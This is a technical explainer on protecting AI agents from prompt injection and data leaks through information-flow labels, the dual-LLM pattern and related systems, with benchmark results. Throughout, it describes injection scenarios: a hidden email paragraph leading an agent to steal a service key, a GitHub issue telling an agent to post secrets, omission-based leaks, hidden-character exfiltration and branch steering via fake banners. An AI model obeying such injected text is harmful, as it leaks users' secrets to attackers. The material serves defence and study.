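Both A and B must be allowed to flow into their join, A ⊔ B. If a program could store the sum *a* + *b* in a file but not *a* alone, it could get around the ban by setting *b* to zero. The join should also be the least restrictive class that both can flow into. A finite set of classes that meets these conditions, with a lowest class for public constants, forms a lattice. The order is also transitive, so a sequence of steps is safe if each step is safe, and a monitor can check an agent's tool calls one at a time.

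Labels for agents usually have two parts. The integrity part is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. Trusted data may go anywhere untrusted data may go, but not the reverse, and anything derived from both is untrusted. The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. Data may flow to a label that removes readers, but not to one that adds them. Only someone who may read both sources should read a text based on both, so the join of two labels is the intersection of their reader sets.

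The case of Priya's sales preview and Marco's question shows how this works. Their colleague Alex has an agent that reads both emails. Alex and Priya may read the preview, and Alex and Marco may read the question. A reply written after reading both has the readers

$$\{\mathrm{Alex},\mathrm{Priya}\}\sqcup\{\mathrm{Alex},\mathrm{Marco}\}=\{\mathrm{Alex},\mathrm{Priya}\}\cap\{\mathrm{Alex},\mathrm{Marco}\}=\{\mathrm{Alex}\}.$$

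Marco is not in the set, so the agent may not send the reply to him without asking. As Microsoft notes, if Priya had copied Marco on the preview, the set would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send it. The check doesn't examine what the reply contains, so "I'll ask Priya" would have the same label as a reply that gave the sales figures.

### How Fides tracks labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a program Microsoft researchers built to apply these ideas to agents. Fides surrounds the model and works in four steps.

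1. It labels each tool result, field by field if necessary. An email's body might be untrusted while its sender's address is trusted, because mail servers can authenticate addresses. The user's request starts as trusted and public.
2. It keeps one label for the whole context, the join of the labels of everything in it. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a context influenced a model's output, so each output gets the label of the entire context.
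3. Before each tool call, it compares the labels of the call and its arguments with the tool's policy, and refuses the call if they don't comply.
4. If a field in a tool result would raise the context's label, it stores the field in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.

Without the last step, a single email from a stranger would make the context untrusted for the rest of the run. This is an example of label creep, in which restrictive labels spread until they block useful actions. The planner can instead give a tool the name of a variable that holds the email, without reading the email itself. The program inserts the text when it calls the tool, and the text keeps its own label, so a trusted call can have an untrusted argument.

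Some tasks require reading the text stored in a variable. The planner can send the variable to a separate model that has no tools, as in the dual-LLM pattern, and get the answer back in another variable. Or it can open the variable, which adds the text to its context and raises the context's label. A designer can set a looser rule for very short answers, such as a yes or no.

### Two policies and the email example

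Fides has two basic policies. The integrity policy applies to consequential actions, such as making a payment, and requires that the decision to act and all the arguments come from trusted data. The reader policy applies to tools that send data out. If *S* is the set of people allowed to read the data and *R* is the set of recipients, the call may go ahead only if

$$R\subseteq S.$$

The reader policy alone does not stop an injection from triggering a call, but it limits where the data can go. A designer can require a tool call to satisfy both policies, or allow it if it satisfies either one. The second option lets users send restricted data to new readers, as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. Security researchers call this robust declassification.

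Suppose Alice's manager also received the two routine emails, and the attacker wrote only to Alice. Without variables, the agent's context becomes untrusted once it reads all three emails, and only Alice may read anything derived from them. The model follows the hidden paragraph and requests the service key. The program allows this because reading the key sends nothing out. It then refuses the fetch call under both policies, because the request came from an untrusted context and the attacker may not read the key.

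Unfortunately, the summary fails both policies too. The model wrote it in an untrusted context, and the manager is not a permitted reader of the attacker's email. The agent has to ask Alice or give up.

With variables, the planner receives only the variable names for the three email bodies. It calls the separate model to summarize them, receives the name of a fourth variable holding the summary, and calls the email tool with that name and the manager's address. The hidden paragraph never reaches the planner, so it can't prompt the planner to request the key. The summary is untrusted and readable only by Alice, but the decision to send it came from her request.

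Whether the manager receives the summary depends on how strict the designer makes the rules. In their tests, Costa and colleagues allowed an email if it satisfied either policy, and their integrity check ignored the labels of the arguments. Under these rules the summary is sent, though the attacker may have distorted it. If the arguments also had to be trusted, the program would block the email.

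Allowing a call that satisfies either policy also weakens the protection against mistakes. If the planner keeps Priya's and Marco's emails in variables, its context stays trusted, so it could send Marco a reply containing the sales figures. To prevent this, the designer has to enforce the reader policy even in a trusted context. But then Alice's agent would need her approval to send her manager a summary of any email the manager had not received.

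### What Fides guarantees

Costa and colleagues show that this kind of label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Consider the steps an agent took in one run, and let *g* be their combined effect on stored data, some of which the attacker can see. Write *d*₁ =_L *d*₂ if two states of the data look the same to the attacker, so that only secrets differ. Explicit secrecy requires that

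$$d_1=_L d_2\;\Rightarrow\;g(d_1)=_L g(d_2).$$

In words, if the agent repeated the same steps with different secrets, the attacker would see no difference. Sending the service key to the attacker's server violates this condition, because the attacker would receive a different key if the secret were different.

Noninterference is stricter because it also covers the possibility that the agent might choose different steps if the secret were different. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, since once the agent had read a secret, it would essentially forbid any action an outsider could see. Fides therefore does not prevent leaks through the agent's choice of steps.

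Denning calls such leaks implicit flows and gives the example of a program that sets *b* to 0 if *a* is 0. If *b* starts at 1, its final value reveals whether *a* was 0, even when the program leaves *b* unchanged. An agent can leak data in the same way. Suppose Alice asks her agent to check the customer file and cancel a call with the supplier if a payment is overdue. The cancellation contains nothing from the file and follows from a trusted request, so the integrity policy allows it. But a supplier who knows about Alice's instruction learns whether the payment is overdue, even if the agent doesn't cancel.

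*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes an attack that uses an agent's omissions to reveal private facts. The attacker shares a page that mixes true and invented facts about someone, then asks the agent to clean it up. The entries the agent refuses to delete show the attacker which facts are true. In a test with live Gmail and Notion connections, 34.7% of the protected items leaked even though a model was checking the agent's work for privacy violations. The paper's defence, which combines its judge model with labels tracked outside the agent's model, reduced the leakage to zero.

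Explicit secrecy also doesn't cover the timing of calls or the size of network messages, and it depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its address lines, which makes the label too strict if someone has since shared the email more widely. Labeling a stranger's text as trusted is worse, because an injection in it can then pass the integrity check. Even changing a label can leak information. Denning describes a file that disappears from a user's view when its class rises, and the disappearance could signal a 0.

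Fides also treats answers to the user as harmless by default, so an injection in a hotel review could make the agent praise a particular destination without violating either policy. The answer would still be labeled untrusted, and the program could show that label to the user.

### The 2025 results

Costa and colleagues tested Fides in 2025 on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They paired each task with every attacker goal in the same environment and assumed the attacker knew which tools the agent had. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have long been superseded.

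With GPT-4o and no policies, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against Fides, whose planner sometimes opened a variable and followed the instructions inside. With policies on, none succeeded against either agent. These counts exclude injections that the benchmark scored as successes even though the program had blocked the call, the policies allowed the action, or only the wording of an answer changed. The checks before each call were therefore the main source of security, while the variables helped the agent finish its work.

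The zero depends on favourable labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any injection in the benchmark used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would be, unlike a designer labelling a company's tools.

The table gives the share of tasks completed with no attack present, averaged equally over the four environments.

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, policies off | 84% | 84% |
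| Fides, policies off | 61% | 78% |
| Ordinary agent, policies on | 42% | 44% |
| Fides, policies on | 50% | 61% |

With policies off, working through variables lowered task completion by 6.3 percentage points with o1 and 23.7 with GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or failed to use the separate model. Only the smaller figure appears in the paper's introduction. With policies on, the completion rate of Fides with o1 was about 23 points lower than that of the unprotected agent. Some of these failures were intentional, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity policy forbids.

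### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

Many real agents ask the user before acting, so it may be unfair to compare a protected agent with an unrestricted one. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts how often each agent needs approval. It also introduces Prudentia, a version of Fides that gives the model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. The results on AgentDojo with GPT-5 were as follows.

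| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Checks labels, no variables | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Fides needed about as many approvals as the agent without variables, although it completed more tasks without any. Prudentia did better partly because it opened variables less often. It can also ask the user to endorse an email as trusted, so one endorsement of an email with a ten-item to-do list can replace ten approvals. But if Alice endorsed the attacker's email by mistake, the integrity policy would no longer stop the calls that email prompted.

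These runs contained no attacks, and the researchers assumed that users would approve the necessary actions. They also assumed that users would stop any harmful action they were asked about, which is optimistic because people in other studies often approved dangerous commands. The extra planning also costs money. On office tasks with GPT-4o, the average cost per task was 1.0 cents with label checks alone, 1.7 cents with Fides and 3.9 cents with Prudentia, whose designers had not yet tried to make it cheaper.

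### The release in Agent Framework

On May 20, 2026, Microsoft released Fides as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that developers label their data sources and state which labels each tool accepts. The framework combines the labels and checks them before each tool call. It uses three confidentiality levels (public, private and user identity) instead of sets of readers. By default, it hides untrusted results in variables.

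The announcement describes an agent that handles problem reports on GitHub. One report contains hidden instructions to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a public comment. The developer has turned off automatic hiding, so the model reads the instructions and may obey them. The framework lets the agent read the file but labels the contents private. If the agent then tries to post them, the framework refuses or asks for approval, because the comment tool accepts only public data.

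The main weakness is that if a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public by default. If Alice's designer forgot to label the inbox, the hidden paragraph would enter the context as trusted text. If the designer also forgot to label the tool that reads the service key, the framework would treat the key as public, and neither check would stop the theft. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead.

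Services can also label their own data. Microsoft worked with GitHub so that GitHub's connector can label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both is not allowed to post to a public repository, which blocks the 2025 GitHub attack. These labels are coarse, so a stranger's text would count as trusted if an employee pasted it into a private repository.

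For services without labels, Microsoft offers a gateway that adds them. For each tool, someone has to specify the structure of its results, write a function that labels them, and write or choose a policy. One of Microsoft's sample policies looks up the current members of a chat channel before the agent posts there. It allows the message if the context is trusted or every member may read the content, and otherwise asks the user.

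### Later evaluations

Two comparisons from the summer of 2026 show how much the results depend on the policies. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) checks labels across a complete plan before any tool runs. With these checks on, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The loss came mainly from plans that passed untrusted tool results to actions requiring trusted data. Costa and colleagues had avoided much of this loss by ignoring the labels of arguments in their integrity check, but this also lets an attacker choose a value such as an account number.

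*APPA* (2026) compares its own system with Fides on other benchmarks. In one set of conditions, the APPA system completed 69.2% to 76.7% of tasks without a successful attack, depending on the model, while one version of Fides completed 35.8% to 45.0%. The paper limits this finding to the configurations it tested, and other Fides policies could perform better or worse.

The most informative recent test involves the command line, where labels are hardest to track. A short command can start a script that opens dozens of files, so a program can't tell beforehand which labels apply. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, built a system that watches each command as it runs. It records every file *f* the command opens and every server *e* it contacts, and computes the command's label as

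$$\ell_{\mathrm{command}}=\ell_{\mathrm{context}}\;\sqcup\;\bigsqcup_{f}\ell(f)\;\sqcup\;\bigsqcup_{e}\ell(e),$$

adding the labels of any variables the planner passed in. Flowsh holds changes to files in a separate layer until it has checked them. It checks each network request before it leaves, including requests that only read a web page. Labels stay attached to files after the session ends, so an agent cannot remove a restriction by saving a secret and opening it the next day.

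The researchers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, three times each. In the attack tests, they assumed that the attacker completely controlled the model's output once it had read an injection, so the results don't depend on how clever the injection was. The tests don't cover wrong labels, however. With no approvals available, none of 40 attacks succeeded against Flowsh, while all 51 succeeded against an agent with almost no restrictions. Flowsh completed 58.8% of the ordinary task runs, compared with 94.1% for the unrestricted agent and 35.3% for a simpler system that treated all command output as untrusted and secret.

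With a simulated user who always made the right decision, Flowsh completed 88.2% of runs and needed 1.2 approvals per completed task. An agent that asked before every action it could not prove safe completed 96.1% but needed 6.7 approvals per completed task. Flowsh also made tasks 17% to 34% slower, depending on the type of task and whether approvals were available.

Flowsh's completion rate varied widely with the kind of data a task used. Without approvals, it completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all six that combined untrusted data with public data, but only 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted data with confidential data, as Alice's task does. With the simulated user, it completed 21 of these 27, with an average of about 2.5 approvals each.

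## Decide what may be released from restricted data

Labels only become more restrictive as an agent reads, which largely explains why Flowsh completed so few tasks on confidential data without approvals. A useful agent therefore needs a way to release some restricted data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two controlled exceptions. Declassification permits a specified release of sensitive information, such as sending Alice's manager a summary of an email the manager never received. Endorsement lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a stated purpose, such as looking up an order by the number in a stranger's email.

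### How one sensitive read restricts everything after it

Suppose Alice gives her agent a few small jobs, one of which involves the customer file.

| Step | Tool call | Who may read the context afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the company's public opening hours | Anyone | Allowed |
| 2 | Read one record in the customer file | Alice and her manager | Allowed |
| 3 | Read a public holiday calendar | Alice and her manager | Allowed |
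| 4 | Email the opening hours to a supplier | Alice and her manager | Refused |
| 5 | Save the opening hours to memory | Alice and her manager | Allowed, with the same restriction on the note |

The email in step 4 contains nothing from the customer file, but it still gets the label of the whole context. The saved note then restricts any later session that loads it. This spread of restrictions is called label creep. *APPA* proves that each read can only remove people from the set of permitted readers, so further reading cannot add a missing recipient back. The email can go out only if someone with authority approves it or the data gets a new label.

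A designer might hope to avoid the problem by dividing the work among several agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested how far that helps, using a simulator that ran no language model at all. Each simulated task was a set of tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. Certain calls introduced a sensitive label. An agent kept that label from then on and passed it to any agent it sent context to. The researchers compared four common layouts (a full mesh, a hub, a ring and a hierarchy), five random networks, and an ideal baseline with exactly the links each task needed. They measured utility loss as

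$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\text{tool calls that introduce or run under a sensitive label}}{\text{all tool calls}}.$$

This measure is a proxy for usefulness. It counts the calls that a strict policy might block, but a real task might succeed or fail whether or not those calls are blocked.

With five agents and 20 calls per task, layouts with more direct links between agents lost less utility. The rank correlation between utility loss and the share of possible links present was −0.96. Loss rose with the average number of steps between agents, with a correlation of 0.87 when ten calls were sensitive. This is probably because an agent that only forwards sensitive context still picks up its label. Both correlations compare only nine layouts, so they are better evidence for ranking layouts than for predicting how much utility each would lose.

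Adding agents also reduced the loss, but the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped in every layout. Alice's designer could do this easily by letting only one agent open the customer file.

Declassification was still necessary. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, those four accounted for a 20% loss that no layout could avoid. The hub layout lost only about five percentage points more than the ideal one. Because the study ran no model, it can't show how often real agents would read sensitive data unnecessarily or find a way around a refusal.

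### Answers from a short list

A typed output is an answer restricted to a fixed form, such as yes or no, or a choice from a list. For example, Costa and colleagues describe an agent that must create a calendar event if an email requests a meeting. A separate model reads the emails, and the software prevents it from generating anything except yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner creates the event, with the details still hidden in a variable. Fides records the type in the answer's label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted text. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the planner they tested, so their benchmark results don't measure how well it works.

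As with a choice among approved links, an answer with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits, and the limits for separate answers add up:

$$\text{total leakage}\;\le\;\sum_i \log_2 N_i .$$

A yes-or-no answer releases at most one bit, but twenty of them can distinguish 2²⁰ (1,048,576) values, enough to find any customer's credit limit below £1 million to the nearest pound. A designer therefore needs to cap the total information released about each record across sessions, as well as the amount released in each answer.

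Typed outputs can also protect the model that chooses actions from instructions in untrusted text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) limits that model's input to whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. In the paper's shopping agent, a separate model turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10. A score can't contain an instruction, and injections stopped succeeding in all three of the paper's case studies.

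But a type that excludes instructions may still leak a secret. Alice's 128-bit service key is a whole number, so one unrestricted integer could carry all of it. A pair of scores from 0 to 10 carries about 6.9 bits, so the pairs for 19 reviews could carry the key if the model reading the reviews had access to it. The stricter system in *APPA* rejects unbounded numbers as well as free text.

An attacker who controls the reading model can also make it return a false answer, such as a score of 10 for a worthless product. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading content from the attacks they defend against. The designer has to decide whether a wrong answer from the list could do serious harm.

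### Estimating which inputs mattered

If the customer record had no influence on the email about opening hours, the email doesn't need the record's label. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues, called permissive propagation, that uses this idea. It estimates which inputs influenced a response, generates the response again from those inputs alone, and gives the new version only their labels. The agent would write the email again without the customer record in its context, and the supplier could receive it. The new email could not copy the record, but the program examined all the inputs before choosing which to drop, so that choice could still reveal something about the record.

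Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, estimate influence in bits. They consider a small random change *U* to the numbers that represent one passage inside the model, and calculate how much the next output token *Y* reveals about that change. If τ is the variance of the change and the matrix *M* describes how sensitive the output is to it, then

$$I(U;Y)\;\le\;\frac{\tau}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(M)+o(\tau)\qquad(\tau\to 0).$$

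A proof checker has verified the mathematics, but the bound applies only as the change becomes vanishingly small. It therefore doesn't cover replacing one customer's record with another's, and the bits don't measure how much of a secret has leaked. They are more useful for ranking passages. In a hiring example, an instruction hidden in a CV scored 82 bits, compared with 27 for the employer's actual criteria. A second language model reads the highest-ranked passages and allows or denies the action. With this ranking, a small judge model did as well as GPT-5.5 on the researchers' tests at about one eighty-first of the cost.

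*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen et al., 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that examines an agent's log after a run. It searches later tool calls for copied or paraphrased source text. If it finds none, it asks a model whether the agent would have made the same call had the source contained something neutral. It also follows data that an agent saves in one session and uses in another. In 400 constructed scenarios, NeuroTaint detected 187 of the 200 cases of influence and raised 16 false alarms. In ten of the 13 cases it missed, the source's meaning survived only indirectly, often after repeated rewording. The review happens too late to recall an email the agent has sent, but a designer can use it to identify releases the policy should have stopped.

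### Recovering from a refusal

When the monitor in *APPA* refuses a forbidden call, it also lists the permitted ways forward, whereas a simple monitor leaves the agent stuck. Depending on the policy, the agent can request approval for that exact call, pass the data through an approved cleaning program, or complete a missing step such as logging a clearance. It can also read the restricted data in a separate branch. The branch starts with a copy of the agent's context and labels, reads the data, and returns a typed answer. The program then discards the rest of the branch. The answer keeps the branch's restrictions unless the operator has written a rule that relaxes them.

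An approval covers one call and doesn't change any labels, so the next email needs its own approval. A fixed rule, a person or another model can give the approval, within limits the operator sets in advance. The paper proves that no call with an unmet release requirement goes ahead without such an approval, though it cannot prove that the approval was wise.

The researchers tested the system on 20 simulated office scenarios. In one, the agent has to find the name of a new employee's assigned buddy in a personnel file and email it without including anything else from the file. With three models, the agent completed 88.0%, 89.5% and 90.0% of its runs, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. Two configurations of Fides completed 36% to 46% of their runs, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35%. This comparison is weak evidence against Fides, because the researchers designed the scenarios around their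 own system's features and wrote Fides policies that lacked several rules the scenarios required.

A more informative test removed parts of the system. Without branches, completion with one model fell from 88.0% to 56.5%, and without the recovery options it fell to 35.0%. No attack succeeded in either case, so the recovery features mainly made the agent more useful. In a separate test of release decisions, the system withheld all 30 unauthorised deliveries and completed 24 of 30 authorised ones, while both Fides configurations withheld all 60, including the authorised ones.

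The results were less favourable on AgentThreatBench, a set of tasks from outside the project. No attack succeeded in 720 runs, but the agent completed 64.2% of tasks with one model and ordinary prompts. One Fides configuration completed 72.5%, with one successful attack in 120 runs.

### Comparing a message with the protected records

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026) uses an isolated judge to decide whether a proposed message reveals anything from the protected records. Ordinary code intercepts every outgoing message and calls the judge when the agent has read protected records and the recipient isn't authorised. The agent can't skip the check, even if someone has persuaded it that its work is routine.

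The study compared the isolated check with detailed instructions about consent in the agent's prompt. When an outsider asked the agent to fill in its part of a shared page, 52.2% of the protected items leaked with the prompt instructions and 0.5% with the isolated check. When the agent was tricked into revealing true entries by deleting false ones, the figures were 75.6% and 2.3%. Replacing the judge with a rule that blocked every unauthorised recipient meant that no harmless tasks were completed, while a rule that allowed everyone raised leakage on the shared page to 24.9%.

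With the judge in place, the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9%, but those tasks didn't require any protected data. Another test is probably more important for a designer who wants data released correctly. In it, the person concerned was willing to consent to a release, but the agent delivered only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under the other defences. The paper attributes this mainly to the agent asking for consent less often.

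The judge can miss reworded facts, and someone could split a fact across several messages that each look harmless. The paper's confidentiality theorem doesn't cover mistakes by the judge. The tests left out prompt injection, so they don't show how the system would handle the attacker's email to Alice.

The judge blocks anything derived from a protected record. If Alice's designer listed the three emails as protected records, the judge would block every accurate summary of them. It is better suited to checking that the summary contains nothing from the customer file.

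### Who decides, and how firm the guarantee is

The middle columns of this table are partly inferred from how each method works, because few of the papers tested attacks on the release decision itself.

| Remedy | Who decides | What an attacker could influence | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed outputs | The designer, by fixing the permitted answers | Which permitted answer comes back | Exact limit on bits, none on truth |
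| Permissive propagation | A program that estimates influence | The estimate, through text in the inputs | Statistical, although the new response cannot copy an input it never received |
| GIF | A model that reads the top-ranked passages | The passages themselves | Statistical, with an exact bound only for tiny changes |
| NeuroTaint | A reviewer, after the run | Log text that the program's model reads | Statistical |
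| *APPA* | A rule, person or model the operator has authorised | The contents of the request for approval | Exact that an approval exists, but its quality varies |
| Isolated check | A separate model | The wording of the proposed message | Statistical |

A statistical check can stop a bad release, but it is a poor basis for allowing one. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that therefore lets a classifier block an action or refer it to someone else, but never authorise it. Each permission to release data works once and covers only one sender, one destination, the exact content, and the current versions of the sources and policy.

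### A release rule for Alice's summary

*Agent libOS* cites earlier work that describes a release by what goes out, who may release it, where, and when. Applying this description to the email example gives a rule in which every line leaves a record.

| Part | Rule | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| What | Plain text of at most 200 words, with no links or attachments, from a session that received only the three emails | The stored text and the session's record of reads |
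| Who | Alice approves the exact text | Her approval, stored with a digital fingerprint of the text |
| Where | The manager's address, taken from Alice's request | The address in the request and in the sent message |
| When | Once, within an hour, and only if the emails and policy have not changed | The times, the version numbers and the record that the program used the approval |
| Veto | A scan for the service key and an isolated comparison with the customer file can each stop the message, but neither can approve it | Both results and the versions of both checks |

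Ordinary code enforces everything except Alice's judgement and the isolated comparison. If anyone changes a word after she approves the text, the fingerprint no longer matches and the program does not send it. The stored copy needs the same access restrictions as the emails, or data could also leak through the audit record.

Alice's approval declassifies the summary for the manager only. It does not endorse the contents, so the summary should keep its untrusted label, and any agent the manager uses should treat it as text from a stranger. If the attacker added a sentence that persuaded the isolated model the summary was safe, the veto would fail, but the summary still could not leak the key or the customer file, because the session that wrote it never had them. The attacker also gains little by hiding data in the choice of words, because the message goes only to the manager.

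A colleague's medical leave is harder to protect, because it can appear in a genuine email that the session has to read. Neither veto checks for it, so Alice has to notice it herself. The approval screen could help by marking which emails the manager has already received.

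## Separate the model that plans from the model that reads

The session that wrote Alice's summary had no tools, so a fixed program had to collect the emails beforehand and send the summary afterwards. That is enough for a task someone has programmed in advance, but an assistant that takes any request needs a model to decide which tools to call. The dual-LLM pattern prevents that model from reading the emails.

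### The pattern on Alice's emails

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant into a planner with tools, a quarantined model without tools, and a controller, which is ordinary software that carries out the calls, stores the results and passes them on. He assumed that the quarantined model could start obeying an attacker at any moment.

1. The controller gives the request to the planner.
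2. The planner outputs a call to fetch the three emails. The controller fetches them, stores them in a variable named EMAILS, and gives the planner only the name.
3. The planner asks for a summary of EMAILS. The controller replaces the name with the text and runs the quarantined model on it.
4. The controller stores the answer as SUMMARY and tells the planner that it is ready.
5. The planner outputs a call to send SUMMARY to the manager, whose address came from Alice. The controller inserts the text and sends the email.

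The hidden paragraph enters only the quarantined model's context, in step 3. That model may follow it and output a request for the service key, but the controller stores the output as text in SUMMARY. Even if nobody recognises the hidden paragraph as an attack, the email cannot add a tool call, because the planner writes every call and receives no information about the emails except whether each step succeeded.

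The planner may receive an answer directly only if code can check that it comes from a fixed list, such as a set of categories. All other output stays in variables. This includes text that one quarantined model produces from another's output, since an injection can make a model repeat it in its answer. Willison calls the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. The protection also fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the planner, or if a user pastes an attacker's text into a request.

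Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, points out that separating the models can improve privacy. Planning needs a strong model, but reading an email is easier, so the quarantined model could be a small one running on Alice's own computer. The company hosting the planner would then receive her request but not her emails.

### What a corrupted answer can still do

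The attacker can still use the email to distort the summary or address its reader, just as they can when Alice's task is split between sessions. Willison's 2023 post describes an injected answer that encodes private data as a block of seemingly meaningless characters and tells the user to paste it into a website to get a funny picture. If the user does, the data leaks without any tool call.

A corrupted answer can also misdirect a correct plan. In an example from Google DeepMind that Willison discusses, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner has the quarantined model extract the address. If an attacker has added text to the notes, the model may return the attacker's address, and the planned email then sends the document to the attacker. The address of Alice's manager can't be replaced this way because it came from her request.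 DeepMind's system CaMeL guards against the substitution by attaching permissions to values.

Private data can leak if the quarantined model receives it together with an attacker's text. Dongol gives a machine-checked proof of this for one agent. Following its plan, the agent reads Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, passes both to the quarantined model to generate a reply, and sends the reply to the attacker. If the model ignored injections, its reply would depend only on the email, but an injected model can quote the notes. The agent therefore fails relative security, which compares it with an agent whose model ignores injections.

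One leaking plan shows that the pattern alone does not guarantee confidentiality, but not that every dual-LLM agent leaks or how often a real model would obey. A monitor that blocks sending anything derived from the notes makes this agent secure, but it also blocks the honest reply.

A designer should therefore assume that whoever receives the quarantined model's output could receive anything in its input. Asking the user to approve the output only partly protects secrets in the input. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a prompt-injected model could hide data in its reply using invisible characters, which even a careful user might miss.

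### Tasks whose next step depends on the text

Alice's task suits the pattern because the same calls work whatever the emails contain. Costa and colleagues define this property formally. In simplified notation, let *D* be the set of possible contents of the user's data, and let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete the task when the contents are *d*. The task is data-independent if

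$$\bigcap_{d\in D} S(d)\neq\varnothing,$$

which means that at least one sequence works in every case. Otherwise the task is data-dependent. "Deal with the supplier's email" is data-dependent, since one email may call for a payment and another for a reply. A planner that only passes variables around, and never learns anything about their contents, can complete only data-independent tasks.

The planner in a data-dependent task has to learn something from text that an attacker may have written before it can choose the next step. *Trident* (2026) grades requests by how much they leave to that text. A request may name the sender, the subject and the account to pay from, but leave the actions to the email. "Do what Jane's email says" leaves everything to the email, and no policy can then always distinguish what the user wanted from what an attacker added.

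Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think agents that can do any task are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current class of language models. Their 2025 paper instead describes six patterns, each of which rules out some tasks. The last column of this table is partly inferred from how each pattern works.

| Pattern | Restriction | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Reacting to what an action returns |
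| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Adding a call that the results show to be necessary |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer | Interpreting one document in the light of another |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted text only through variables | Choosing actions from free text |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program before any data arrives | Doing anything the program does not provide for |
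| Context minimisation | The program removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Using the prompt's wording in the answer |

These restrictions limit some agents more than others. A database assistant that cannot read its query results cannot judge whether they answer the question. A fixed plan can also allow too much. If a file assistant commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files, an injection can still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

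Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss for email and calendar assistants, because these assistants shouldn't take new instructions from emails. That seems right for Alice's summary, but it is less convincing for a request like "triage my inbox and handle what is there", which *Trident* gives as an example of what people want agents to do.

### Writing the plan before reading the screen

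*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this pattern to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such agents normally look at the screen again before each action, but here the planner never sees it. Instead, the planner writes a complete program in advance, with branches for the situations it expects. As the program runs, one quarantined model describes the screen and another checks a prediction about it, such as "a cookie banner is visible". The program clicks only after the yes-or-no answer has selected a branch.

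These programs average 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches for tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Roughly half of each plan consists of fallbacks that a given run does not use.

The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software. Without isolation, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the tasks that the benchmark can check automatically. With isolation, it completed 31 of those 109 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts. Retrying helps only if something can identify the successful attempt and the failed ones do no harm, which is doubtful for a task like sending email.

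The paper also reports a 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model, whose success rate rose from 24.4% to 29.0%. The higher rate is for the best of three isolated attempts, and both rates include 30 tasks that count as successes by default. On the other 339 tasks, the isolated agent completed 51 on its first attempt and the ordinary agent completed 60, so isolation caused a small loss for a user who gets one attempt.

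Isolation used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version that called the planner again at every step, as Fides does, used 29.6 times as many.

An attacker cannot add a step to the program but can influence which branch it takes, an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They built an advertisement that imitated a cookie banner. The plan included a step for dismissing such banners, so the program clicked the advertisement and opened the attacker's site. Comparing the screen with the page's code stopped the attack for one type of advertisement but not for another. A second model could not reliably tell false banners from real ones without also blocking legitimate tasks.

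Fixing the list of actions gives less protection here than in Alice's case. "Send an email to the manager" has a definite meaning, but a click can log in, delete data or open a malicious site depending on where it lands. The quarantined model supplies the coordinates for that click.

### Passing messages between agents

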